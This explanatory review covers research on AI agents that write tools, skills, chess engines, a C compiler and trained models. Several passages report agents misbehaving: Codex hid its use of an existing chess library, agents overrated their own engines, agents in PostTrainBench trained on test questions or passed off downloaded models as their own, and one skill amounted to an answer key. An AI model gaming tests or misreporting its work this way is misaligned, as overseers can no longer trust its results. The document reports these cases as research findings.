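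Three systems from 2023 introduced the main ideas. LATM ("large language models as tool makers") divides the work between two models. A strong, expensive model writes a Python function that solves a few examples of a task, then tests it on further examples. A cheaper model handles every later request by calling the function with the right input. In CREATOR, a model writes a tool for the problem in front of it, decides how to apply it, runs the code and corrects it if it fails.

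Voyager plays the video game Minecraft. It writes short programs for tasks in the game and saves the working ones in a library, where later programs can call them. Zhang (2026) points out in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of experiments on tools and skills, that Voyager's developers also tested the library in a new Minecraft world. That is a harder test than reusing a program in the world where the agent wrote it.

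### When a tool pays for itself

The division of labour in LATM is meant to save money. Suppose that making a tool costs $C$, and that handling a request costs $c_0$ without the tool and $c_1$ with it. The tool has paid for itself after

$$n = \frac{C}{c_0 - c_1}$$

requests. If making it costs 2 dollars and each request costs 1 cent instead of 5, that happens after $200/4 = 50$ requests.

Failures raise the number of requests a tool must handle to break even. If half of all attempts produce a working tool, and tests reveal which ones do, a working tool costs 4 dollars on average and breaks even after 100 requests. If a 2-dollar tool fails on a tenth of requests and the agent does those directly, the average request costs 1.5 cents and the tool breaks even after 58. A failure that nobody notices may cost far more than the formula allows for.

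*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from an Amazon warehouse, where an agent follows a written procedure to diagnose alarms at the loading dock. Generating a library of tools for the procedure took a one-time total of about 800,000 tokens. With the tools, the agent produced 6,225 tokens per alarm instead of 14,998, so after roughly 91 alarms the savings matched the tokens used to generate the library. The agent has since used the library on more than 5,000 alarms.

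This estimate assumes that all tokens cost the same, but the model that made the tools is larger than the one that uses them. If the larger model's tokens cost five times as much, the library would need about 456 alarms to break even, which is still few. The estimate also leaves out the experts who specified the right answers for thousands of test cases, and their time may well have cost more than the tokens.

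### Skills written before the first attempt

Skills take less effort to write than tested programs, because most skills are mainly text. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 60% of a sample of more than 767,000 published skills consisted of a single file of instructions. The paper's benchmark measures how much skills help and whether agents can write useful ones.

The latest version of the benchmark has 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most of the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. Each task has a verifier and a few skills that people wrote for its whole class of problems. Automatic checks rejected skills that contained a task's answer. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times without skills and three times with the human-written ones. The skills raised the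 average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

In one task, the agent has to use records of US rivers to identify monitoring stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for this and explained which functions to call, they passed 68.5% of the time. Skills helped most in natural science, where the average gain was 28.8 points, compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that models already know more of the standard procedures in fields like the last two.

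An agent that doesn't think of the right distribution when it solves the task will probably not think of it when it writes a skill either. Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on three of the combinations. One session of the agent read the task and looked at its files, with instructions to write skills but not to solve the task. It had a single skill to help it, Anthropic's guide to writing skills. A fresh session then attempted the task with the new skills, but without the first session's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed:

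| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Pass rates fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points with the self-written skills, which suggests that the skills did more than repeat what the agents already knew. Li and colleagues looked for the reasons in a small set of runs, which they chose because the conditions differed most there.

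In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never listed, read or mentioned the new skills. With Claude Code, both sessions worked in the same sandbox, and the first session could use up the run. In one task, the first session had made a correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder because it was not supposed to solve the task. The log ends before it finished writing the skill.

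Skills that the second session did use could pass on a mistake. One skill described the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both sessions that received it ran the script without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the verifier to accept millimetres too, so the task may have been ambiguous. The most successful self-written skill was close to an answer key, since it named the exact parts of a web app that the verifier would check.

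The audit doesn't fully explain the losses. An unopened skill can't mislead an agent, so Codex and Gemini CLI should have done about as well as they did without skills, yet they lost the most. A few runs were missing, but counting them all as passes would recover only about 1 of the 11.3 points Codex lost and 3 of the 11.5 Gemini CLI lost. An earlier version of the benchmark found a loss of only 1.3 points. In the new version, agents write skills and solve tasks in separate sessions, which the task format it was built on did not support, so some of the larger loss may come from the handover between sessions.

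Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *FinSkillBench*, found that self-written skills barely improved agents' performance in investment management. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with human-written ones. Agents that wrote their own skills used about twice as many tokens in a typical run. They also had to write the skills and solve the task within the same limit of 12 turns, so writing left fewer turns for solving.

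The human-written packages contained tested programs as well as advice, and the agents without them had no finance tools. This difference matters most in tasks with heavy calculation. The human-written package raised the score from 0.247 to 0.719 when the task was to find the best portfolio without constraints, but the score stayed at 0.68 when the task was to extract standard figures from company filings.

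To optimise a portfolio, the agent has to pass a table of 900 numbers to a solver. If a model copies them out, it tends to change some of the last digits, which changes the answer. The scripts in the package receive the exact numbers directly. Written advice, however good, can't replace these scripts, so some of the advantage of the human-written packages comes from their code.

### Skills revised after practice

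In both of these benchmarks, agents wrote skills before they had seen how their attempts turned out. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, compared several ways of producing skills for the same 148 tasks in business software. The agent was always Codex with GPT-5:

| Where the skills came from | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| No skills | 16.9 |
| Written in one go | 11.5 |
| Revised using the agent's own feedback | 12.8 |
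| The same, but on batches of tasks | 16.2 |
| Drawn from records of past runs and their results | 20.0 |
| Revised in batches using a teacher's feedback | 22.1 |

Skills that agents wrote in one go again did more harm than good, as did skills based on the agent's own opinion of its work. Skills were useful when they drew on records of real attempts, including whether each one passed. The standard deviations reach 3 points, so the order of the best two methods means little, but the gap between 11.5% and 20.0% is too large to dismiss.

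Storing lessons from earlier runs did not help agents on every set of tasks. Ke and colleagues gave agents a growing catalogue of tools and tested a method that stores such lessons. It raised the pass rate from 30.2% to 38.6% on business tasks, but on a second, more varied set of tasks it scored 10.1%, slightly below the 12.2% of agents that stored nothing.

A skill can also improve results on the tasks the agent practised on without helping much with others. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, measured this for six existing methods, five of which revise a skill repeatedly. They used one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, on six benchmarks that included spreadsheets, software bugs and health questions. If $G_{\text{train}}$ is the gain over having no skill on the practice tasks and $G_{\text{test}}$ the gain on new tasks, they define

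$$\text{Retention} = G_{\text{test}} - G_{\text{train}}$$

For example, one method raised the score on practice spreadsheets by 17.5 points, from 42.5% to 60%, but raised the score on new spreadsheets by only 2.5 points, from 27.5% to 30%. Its retention, the second gain minus the first, was therefore −15 points.

Six methods on six benchmarks produced 36 final skills, of which 21 improved the score on the practice tasks. Of those 21, five kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 skills made the agent perform worse on new tasks than it did with no skill.

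The skills that transferred badly were often fixes for one task written as rules for every task. In one case, an instruction to create a summary file when the task asked for one became an instruction to always create one. The score rose by 5 points on practice tasks and fell by 5 points on new tasks.

Piao and colleagues tested whether a language model could spot such problems by reading the skills. When the model compared finished skills, it gave the higher rating to the one that did better on new tasks in 108 of 126 pairs. It was much worse at judging single revisions. Its predictions correlated weakly with the actual effects on spreadsheet tasks (0.39) and not at all on biomedical tasks, so an agent has to run its tasks again to find out whether a revision helps.

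Piao and colleagues then developed a method that keeps only a guide for writing skills, not the skills themselves. The guide has six parts, on matters such as how to read a task and how to check the result. For each task, the agent uses the guide to write a new skill and discards it afterwards, so file names and other details of one task can't end up in the instructions for the next. The method accepts a revision of the guide only when the number of validation tasks it repairs is more than double the number it spoils, so a revision that breaks two tasks must fix at least five.

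This method scored highest on all six benchmarks. It reached 60% on new spreadsheets and 47.5% on new software bugs, compared with 40% and 25% for the best existing methods. It was also the only method that checked its output and could retry once, which may account for some of the difference. On software bugs, it gained 12.5 points on the practice tasks and 30 on the new ones, which is odd because learning from practice should usually help most on the practice tasks. But there were only 40 new tasks, so a few lucky results would change the score a lot.

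The agents in SkillsBench also wrote a fresh skill for each task, and they did worse than when they had no skill. Piao and colleagues' agent had several advantages over them. People wrote the first version of its guide, practice had improved the guide, the agent always read the skill it had written, and it got a second chance if its check failed. Their experiment doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

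Second attempts alone can improve an agent's results considerably. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. After a failed attempt, a separate session of the same model diagnoses what went wrong from the screens and actions, without seeing the skill or the correct solution. The agent then edits the relevant file of its skill, such as the plan or the instructions for finding a button, and tries again. With at most two rounds of revision, this raised Qwen3.6-Plus's success rate from 53.3% to 69.5%.

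Chen and colleagues also let the model make three ordinary attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. This solved 62.8% of tasks and used slightly more tokens. Trying again could therefore have produced more than half of the 16.2-point gain, and revising the skills added the other 6.7 points. Both methods need a way to recognise success, to determine when to stop or which attempt to keep.

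The saved skills also raised the success rate on later Android tasks from 55.2% to 61.2%. However, these tasks were variants of earlier ones, and Chen and colleagues caution that skills may transfer less well to unfamiliar kinds of apps.

### Tools that pass tests

A program is easier to check than written advice, because a computer can run it on hundreds of cases, and it usually does the same thing each time. The Amazon system relies on this. Its procedure has 44 decision steps, many of which ask whether some measurement has crossed a threshold. The agent used to write new database queries for every step of every alarm. Kujanpää and colleagues had a language model turn each step into a function in advance, and they counted a function as successful only if it answered all of its 100 to 200 unseen test cases correctly:

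| What the tool maker had to work with | Successful functions (%) |
|---|---|
| The written procedure | 75.7 |
| The procedure and a record of trial queries | 84.9 |
| The procedure and up to three rounds of tests and repairs | 89.3 |
| All of these | 94.5 |

Combining the trial queries with the tests works best because each finds things the other can't. The queries run on the live database and reveal details that the procedure leaves out, such as field names and the form of missing values. The tests reveal mistakes in the function itself.

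Most of the remaining failures came from four steps. For three, neither the procedure nor the training cases covered certain unusual inputs, such as a negative denominator, so the tool maker had no way to discover the right answer. The fourth was ambiguous about which period to average over. In a further experiment with a different model, Claude Opus, adding training cases for the unusual inputs raised the success rate to 96.6%, and also clarifying the procedure raised it to 99.9%.

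The tools cut the median time per alarm by 42%. They also reduced the share of alarms the agent handled wrongly, from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. Without the tools, the agent sometimes replaced the measurement named in the procedure with a similar one, or reached the right conclusion but reported it incorrectly. If a tool fails, the agent can still write its own query.

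As in LATM, one model makes the tools and smaller ones use them. Success depends heavily on the maker. A weaker model, GLM-4.7 Flash, produced successful functions only 65.8% of the time with the same trial queries, tests and repairs. Experts defined the correct answers, and a person still reviews each corrected tool before it goes into use.

Agents sometimes make tools without anyone having planned it. In a June 2026 experiment, researchers gave agents programming problems in unfamiliar languages. One of these was Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, each a single character. To print the letter A, a program can add 1 to a memory cell 65 times and then print the cell. Writing anything substantial this way is tedious and error-prone, but generating it from Python is easy. The expression

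`"+" * 65 + "."`

produces the whole program for the letter A. Strong agents solved the Brainfuck problems by writing Python programs that generated the answer. When the researchers forbade this, the agents' scores dropped sharply.

A generator of this kind is a small specialist solver for writing Brainfuck, built from known methods. The agents relied heavily on it for their results, but they had written it themselves. Their helper code also improved the results of some weaker models, which might not have written such code.

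The tools in these experiments are small compared with a chess engine, and agents that redesign their own harness change much more than one function at a time. But agents can test and repair larger programs in the same way, as long as they have something to test them against.

### What the comparisons can show

The studies differ in whether the agents had practised, whether they had a verifier, and whether they wrote advice or code. Comparing a failure in one study with a success in another therefore can't show which difference mattered. Comparisons within a study are more informative. In Ke and colleagues' experiment, skills based on past runs beat skills written in one go by 8.5 points. In the Amazon system, tests and repairs added 9.6 points once the tool maker had the trial queries.

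The effect of giving an agent code rather than advice is harder to isolate. Zhang discusses two systems for web agents, one that mainly gives the agent written routines and one that gives it executable programs. In the main comparison between them, the systems also differed in how they checked new skills and which actions the agent could take. Narrower tests separated some of these factors, but only on one shopping website.

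Results also depend on how much computation the agent without skills is allowed. Zhang describes a study by Hajimiri and colleagues in which three methods for augmenting web agents seemed to help. The researchers then gave an ordinary agent 15 steps instead of 10 and shortened its descriptions of web pages. Overall, it did as well as the augmented agents or better, often with fewer tokens. The original comparison is still useful for deciding whether to install one of these methods as it stands, but someone with a fixed budget needs the second comparison.

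Comparing runs in which an agent opened a skill with runs in which it didn't is also misleading, because the agent chose when to open one. Another study that Zhang reviews tested 17 models on coding and mathematics. Some of the models succeeded more often on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on the other tasks. But they succeeded even more often on those same tasks when they had no access to skills. They had apparently retrieved skills mostly for easier tasks, which made the skills look helpful.

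Chance can make skills look harmful to particular tasks. Suppose that an agent passes every task with probability one half, whether or not it has a skill. If it attempts each task once with the skill and once without, it will pass without the skill and fail with it on

$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$$

of tasks, although the skill has no effect at all. Zhang calculates that with three attempts in each condition, about 34% of tasks would show a lower pass rate with the skill.

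In SkillsBench, the human-written skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, but chance alone could easily produce drops of this size. Each task had 54 runs per condition (18 combinations with three runs each), so the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs, and a drop of 1.9 points amounts to one. Li and colleagues found plausible reasons for some of the drops, such as skills that prescribe an unnecessarily heavy method. The average gain of 16.6 points is based on more than 9,000 runs and is much more reliable.

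## Complete solvers that agents build from known methods

A chess engine is much larger than the tools in those experiments, and its parts must work together through whole games without an illegal move. In June 2026, Acher and Jézéquel reported that coding agents had written 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages, although nobody had told the agents how a chess engine works.

### How an engine picks a move

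Many engines find the legal moves in a position by listing every move that follows the pieces' movement rules, then discarding those that would leave the moving player's king in check.

The search can skip most sequences of moves. Suppose you know that move A leaves you a pawn ahead against the best defence. You turn to move B and find a reply that wins your knight. You can now drop B without looking at the other replies, because B is already worse than A. This trick is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes which move the engine picks. With 35 legal moves in each position, a search of two moves by each side ends in $35^4$, or about 1.5 million, positions. If the engine always happened to try the best move first, it would need to evaluate only

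$$35^2 + 35^2 - 1 = 2449$$

of them. Real engines don't know the best move in advance, so much of the skill in writing one goes into guessing a good order.

If a search stops at a fixed depth just after a queen takes a pawn, the engine counts the extra pawn but not the loss of the queen on the next move. Engines therefore keep searching captures until none is worth making, which is called quiescence search. They also store positions they have already searched, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position.

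A simple chess evaluation function adds up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth roughly nine pawns, and gives small bonuses for things like a sheltered king. Today's strongest engines use a neural network instead.

An agent can check its move generator exactly with perft, the count of move sequences. Complete games against another engine show whether its own engine plays legally and on time. The results of those games also give a rating. If the engine scores a fraction $s$ of the points in $N$ games, its estimated lead over the opponent and the standard error of that estimate are

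$$\Delta = -400 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right), \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10 \,\sqrt{N s (1-s)}}$$

A score of 75% means a lead of 191 Elo points. After 20 games with an even score, the standard error is 78 points, so the true difference could easily be 150 points in either direction. A match of that length is too short to detect a 20-point improvement. Reducing the standard error to 11 points takes about 1,000 games.

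### What the person was allowed to say

Acher ran all the sessions himself between February and April 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Most sessions began with a short request for a chess engine in a particular language. The request included the Elo rating as a goal but no instructions for reaching it.

After that, Acher followed a fixed policy. He could install missing software, paste in error messages, ask for an evaluation or write something like "improve the Elo", but he could not suggest an algorithm or a way to represent the board. Acher and Jézéquel later checked 374 follow-up prompts from 24 of the engines and found none that broke this policy. The median engine took 14 prompts. Acher decided when to stop, usually when further attempts no longer seemed to strengthen the engine.

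The agents wrote 29 of the engines from scratch under this policy. The other five included two translations of an existing engine and one engine that Acher steered much more closely.

The agents built at least one working engine in every language. For several languages, including the typesetting language TeX and the proof language Lean, Acher and Jézéquel could find no earlier open-source engine of comparable scope. TeX has no arrays, and its procedures can return a value only by changing a global variable. For Brainfuck, which has eight commands, Claude Code wrote a Python program of about 7,400 lines that generates 5.6 megabytes of Brainfuck code. Codex's Brainfuck engine met the requirement only partly, because some of its logic stayed in Python.

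A working engine isn't always practical. The one Claude Code wrote in Brainfuck looks only three half-moves ahead and takes more than 30 seconds per move, so it loses on time in a normal tournament. It is one of seven engines that have no independent rating.

Acher and Jézéquel estimated costs by applying the same price per token to both agents. A typical first version in a mainstream language such as Java or Python cost $2 to $30, and the median for all mainstream engines was about $40. Engines in COBOL and Brainfuck cost about $60 to $480. In the expensive sessions, most of the money went into playing test games, reading the results and trying again.

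### How strong the engines were

To compare the engines fairly, Acher and Jézéquel had them play five opponents of known strength, with two minutes per side and an extra second for each move. Some engines lost every one of these games, so games among the 34 engines helped to place them. This table gives a selection:

| Language | Agent | Agent's own rating | Independent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
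| Java | Claude Code | 2212 | 2096 |
| Rust | Claude Code | 1879 | 1989 |
| Ruby | Claude Code | 1840 | 1753 |
| Python | Codex | 1800 | 1616 |
| C | Claude Code | 1997 | 1440 |
| Assembly | Codex | 2481 | 1403 |
| COBOL | Codex | 1600–1700 | 1365 |
| SQL | Claude Code | 900–1020 | 523 |

The only engines above 1900 were written in Java and Rust. Codex translated the best Java engine into both Rust and COBOL. The Rust version reached 1922 and the COBOL version 1404, although the design was the same, which suggests that the language itself makes a difference.

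Speed explains only part of the differences in strength. The fastest C engine searched about 4.2 million positions per second, a hundred times as many as a Python engine, yet both C engines were weaker than the Python engine in the table. Two engines written in the same language could also differ by hundreds of points. There were too few sessions per language to tell how much of this was chance.

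The best engines the agents built were about as good as a competent amateur's program. Two of them beat Rustic, an engine written by a person and rated 1820, in direct matches. Top engines are rated 3500 or more, and an engine rated 2100 would score about one point in 3,000 games against one of them. Acher asked only for improvement, not for a particular rating. Top engines also contain decades of tricks that their developers tuned over millions of games.

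The comparison with a model's own chess is closer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which is newer than any model in the study, reached 2071 on the Lichess scale when choosing its own moves. The engine was rated on a different scale, so these ratings don't establish which plays better, but an engine of this quality may add little strength to the newest models. It would still be useful for analysing thousands of positions, because it costs almost nothing to run.

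### How the agents misjudged their engines

The agents tested their work without being told how. Of the 34 engines, 26 included a perft test and 30 included a way to play matches against Stockfish. The median engine had its first perft test by the second prompt.

The agents were much worse at measuring their engines' strength. Twenty-three engines have both a rating from the agent that built them and an independent one. The agent's rating was more than 200 points too high for 15 of them and too low for only three. The assembly engine had the largest error, 1,078 points. Its agent rated it at 2481, but against an opponent that really played at that level, it would score about one point in 500 games.

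When Acher and Jézéquel repeated the agents' own tests for 11 chess engines, nine came out within 150 points of the original claim. The new ratings were still 348 points too high on average, so chance can't explain the overestimates. The agents typically ran only 10 to 30 games against each opponent, at a fraction of a second per move. They also relied on Stockfish's adjustable strength setting, but on Acher's computer, Stockfish set to 2400 played at only about 2050.

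An agent that overrates its engine also wastes effort, because it uses the rating to decide which changes to keep, and it may stop too soon. Codex reported that one of its C engines played at 1670 to 1972, but the engine's real level was about 1400. The session ended after four prompts and about $22.

Acher and Jézéquel then restarted work on the other C engine, with the same model, a limit of 30 prompts and opponents of reliably known strength. The engine's rating rose from 1415 to 1798 for about $30. (The 1415 was calculated slightly differently from the 1440 in the table.) This was a single trial, and the agent also had more time to work. Separating the effect of the extra time from that of the more reliable test would require giving another agent the same extra time with the old test.

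### A new engine from an old blueprint

The agents did more than call an existing solver, but they might have copied one. Engines such as Stockfish have been public for years and are almost certainly in the models' training data.

Acher and Jézéquel looked for copying by checking which libraries each engine depended on, which ones its core code loaded, whether it contained distinctive constants from well-known engines, and whether the agent had said it was adapting someone else's work. Twenty-seven of the 29 engines written from scratch passed.

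One of the two exceptions was supposed to be written in CSS, a language for laying out web pages. Codex used CSS to draw the board but, without disclosing it, used python-chess, an existing Python library, for the rules. The other was a Rust engine that used a library for the board and legal moves but had its own search and evaluation.

Calling a good library is usually the right decision outside an experiment, but it was a failure here because Acher wanted to know whether the agent could write the engine itself. The CSS case also confirms that good moves are weak evidence of who wrote the solver, since the library was discovered only by inspecting the code.

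The 27 engines that passed still share a design. Acher and Jézéquel compared the quiescence search in 26 engines and found the same five steps in all of them. The code was worded differently, and even the most similar pair, a Java engine and its direct translation into Rust, shared only 47% of their vocabulary. Pairs in different languages usually shared 15–30%. But 11 of the 26 engines skip captures that can't gain enough to matter, and all 11 set the margin at 9 to 9.5 pawns, which matches the value on the Chess Programming Wiki, a public reference site. Nineteen of the 26 also use the wiki's term "stand pat" for the score a player gets by declining to capture anything.

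The agents therefore seem to have learned a publicly known design well enough to implement it in almost any language. That takes more than copying, especially in TeX, where they found no engine to imitate. It also fits the idea that a language model is likely to produce the right program when that program resembles published ones. This partly answers critics who say that a general system must be able to make its own specialists, since these agents could make one when they had a known method.

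The study doesn't test what happens when agents have no existing design to follow. For a newly invented board game, an agent could probably reuse alpha-beta pruning, which works for any game in which two players take turns and see the whole board. But it would have to write the move generator from the rules, with no published counts to check it against. It could test new versions of its engine against old ones, but not against rated opponents. Acher also chose the task, so none of the agents had to notice that it was bad at chess and decide that an engine was worth writing.

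### Sable and the effect of a person's direction

A hobbyist's chess engine suggests that AI can write much stronger engines. In *Sable 1.6*, posted on a computer chess forum in June 2026, Hogarth (2026) announced that he and Claude had built a C++ engine in about a week. Claude wrote all the code. The engine evaluates positions with a neural network, which Hogarth trained on his own PC using games the engine played against itself.

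Hogarth estimated Sable's rating at about 3200 on the scale of CCRL, a widely used engine rating list. He based this on 640 games against four versions of other engines with published ratings:

| Opponent's rating | Games | Sable's score | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 | 100 | 70% | 3150 |
| 3057 | 180 | 76% | 3260 |
| 3166 | 180 | 54% | 3195 |
| 3252 | 180 | 43% | 3200 |

This is a better test than most of the agents in the chess study devised. The builder still ran it himself, though.

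Another forum member soon tested Sable against nine other engines. It scored 29.9% in 72 games and finished ninth, with a rating of 3356. This rating, which is higher than Hogarth's estimate, depends on the tester's assumption that Stockfish plays at 3800, the midpoint of a range found through Google. After Hogarth asked about the difference, the tester suggested lowering every figure by 150 points, which would put Sable at 3206. That is close to Hogarth's figure, but it is weak confirmation because the tester suggested the change only after Hogarth's question. The games do show that Sable can compete with established engines.

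When asked who chose the techniques, Hogarth said Claude had suggested most of them, including the board representation and the search methods. He set goals, ran the training and the games, and judged whether gains were real or just noise. But he also told Claude to add a neural network trained on self-play, and Acher's policy ruled out naming a technique like this.

Sable's estimated rating is about 1,100 points above that of the best engine in the chess study. The person's direction, the neural network and the more careful testing probably all contributed to the gap, but we can't separate their effects using only one project. Nobody in the forum discussion checked Sable's code for copying either, although one member complained that AI steals and mixes other people's code.

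### A compiler written by sixteen agents

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language. They worked for two weeks without internet access and used almost $20,000 worth of tokens. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. It also passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

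Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote none of the compiler, but he specified parts of its design, such as an internal format that makes programs easier to optimise. He also set up a simple loop that restarted each agent whenever it finished. The agents claimed tasks by creating small text files, so that no two would work on the same one. He put most of his effort into the tests. When the agents kept breaking old features while adding new ones, he added automatic checks to stop this.

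Carlini's most important contribution was a test that let the agents work on Linux in parallel. Before Linux, each agent could work on a different failing test. Compiling Linux was one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. The new test compiled most of Linux with GCC, an existing C compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve those files, and recompiling some of them with GCC narrowed it down. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files.

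GCC, an existing specialist solver, helped the agents build a new one, much as Stockfish did in chess. For a problem that no program can solve yet, someone would have to find another check, such as running the finished product to see whether it works. That test gives far less information about where a mistake is.

The compiler also still relies on GCC for a small piece of code, in an old 16-bit format, needed to start Linux on ordinary PC processors. It calls GCC because Claude's version came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its own assembler and linker, which do the last stages of the work, were still unreliable. Even with all optimisations on, it produces programs that run less efficiently than those from GCC with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke something else. He concluded that the project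 had nearly reached the limits of that model.

Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the C compiler Clang, was generally impressed by Claude's compiler. Lattner also thinks that designing software and maintaining it over time become more important as AI takes over implementation.

Agents struggle more when they must first work out what a program should do. Acher and Jézéquel describe ProgramBench, a test from May 2026 in which agents had to rebuild 200 existing programs using only the documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The best model at the time rebuilt none completely. The agents had no internet access and a budget of only $9 per task, so the missing specification is only one possible reason for this result.

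### Training a specialist model

Some problems call for a neural network instead of a handwritten program. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can train one. The agents were given small language models that had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. An agent had ten hours and one powerful graphics processor to make a model as good as possible at a single test, such as school mathematics or writing Python functions. It had to find its own data and write its own training code. Four models and seven tests gave 28 combinations.

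In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model from Google that solved none of the Python problems in its first test. The agent collected about 203,000 examples and started training, but training hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. With four hours left, the agent switched to 20,000 examples, which raised the score to 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3%.

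The human baseline is the set of official versions of the same models, which their developers trained to follow instructions. An agent's progress can be expressed as the share of the distance from the untrained model to the official one:

$$\frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}{S_{\text{official}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}$$

In March 2026 the best agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the untrained models and 51.1 for the official ones. It had therefore covered $15.7/43.6$, or 36%, of the distance. In November, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, published newer results:

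| Who trained the models | Score | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 66% |
| The developers | 51.1 | 100% |

The agents have clearly improved, although the test conditions were not identical. The figures for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek come from Gao and colleagues' own runs, which used a weaker processor but gave the agents extra guidance and ready-to-use data.

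The developers spent far more computation, sometimes thousands of hours on such processors, but they wanted models that are good at many things. An agent has to improve only one score, so it can do better on narrow tasks. One agent brought a Google model to 89% on a test of calling functions correctly, against 67% for the official version. Another brought a Hugging Face model to 91% on the same test, against 84% for the official version. The second result is more impressive because Hugging Face had trained its model specifically to use tools. At creative writing, however, the March leader's models scored 7.8 and the official ones 70.2.

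Part of the early progress was also basic. The untrained models often failed because they didn't answer in the required format, and showing them a few worked examples raised their score from 7.5 to 18.1 without any training.

Agents sometimes used existing models to produce their results. In 10 of its 28 runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained the small model on the output of a larger one. The rules allow this, but much of the resulting skill was already in the larger model. Rank and colleagues also caught agents breaking the rules by training on the test questions or submitting a downloaded official model as their own work. As with the CSS chess engine, the score alone would have given the wrong idea of what the agent had built.

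A model can be taught to train other models. Gao and colleagues created 281 practice tasks, mostly from published research, and had strong models attempt them. The researchers kept only the sessions that avoided common mistakes and ended with a better model, then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, on these records. Its score on the benchmark rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's. It improved the model it was given in 26 of the 28 combinations, up from 11 before this training.

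It remained weak at competition mathematics, although the practice tasks included many hard mathematical problems. The strong models had rarely made measurable progress on those problems, so there were few successful sessions to learn from.

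## Algorithms that nobody had written before

The chess engines, the compiler and the small trained models all use techniques that people had already published. A system limited to published techniques could not solve a problem that no known method can solve, so the hardest thing a general system must do is invent a new method.

### New methods and new combinations

Researchers can check whether a method is new by searching the literature, but a technique may be missing from it only because nobody thought it worth writing down. Nearly every real invention reuses old parts.

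*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026), a paper on fast ways to multiply tables of numbers, draws a more useful distinction, between progress from new frameworks and progress from good instances within a framework. An instance can break a record just because someone found better settings for an existing framework. People also spend most of their time on instances. The field measures speed by an exponent, where lower is better. Coppersmith and Winograd brought it below 2.3755 in 1990, and 36 years of refining the same framework lowered it only to 2.3712.

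Mathematics can occasionally settle whether an algorithm is new. If someone has proved that a framework can't get past a certain limit, any result past that limit must use something outside the framework. Few fields have such limits. Elsewhere we depend on specialists' judgement, and we can also check whether other people had the same idea at the same time, which would suggest that it was easy to find.

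### How the search loop works

In many systems that discover algorithms, a language model repeatedly proposes changes to a program and a verifier scores them. This process resembles Levin's search, except that the language model picks the programs to try.

A small puzzle shows the steps. The task is to put as many ones as possible into a square grid so that no four of them form the corners of a rectangle with sides along the rows and columns. (This is a case of the Zarankiewicz problem, to which *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies such a loop.)

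1. A person supplies a starting program, a verifier and some instructions. Suppose the program goes through the grid row by row and writes a one wherever this doesn't complete a rectangle. On a 3×3 grid it fills the first row, then manages a single one in each of the others, which makes five.
2. The system takes a program from its collection, shows it to a language model and asks for an improvement.
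3. The model proposes a change, for example to leave the cells on the diagonal until last.
4. The verifier runs the new program, rejects any grid that contains a rectangle and counts the ones. The 3×3 grid now has six. On a 4×4 grid, the same change raises the count from seven to nine. Both are the best possible.
5. The system adds the program to its collection if the score is good enough, then returns to step 2.

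The loop searches for programs and not for individual grids, so one good idea can help with many sizes at once.

If the system kept only the best program, it would soon try only small variations on a single idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to prevent this. One is to let several separate collections of programs, called islands, develop side by side. The other, called MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if it scores lower than programs of other types.

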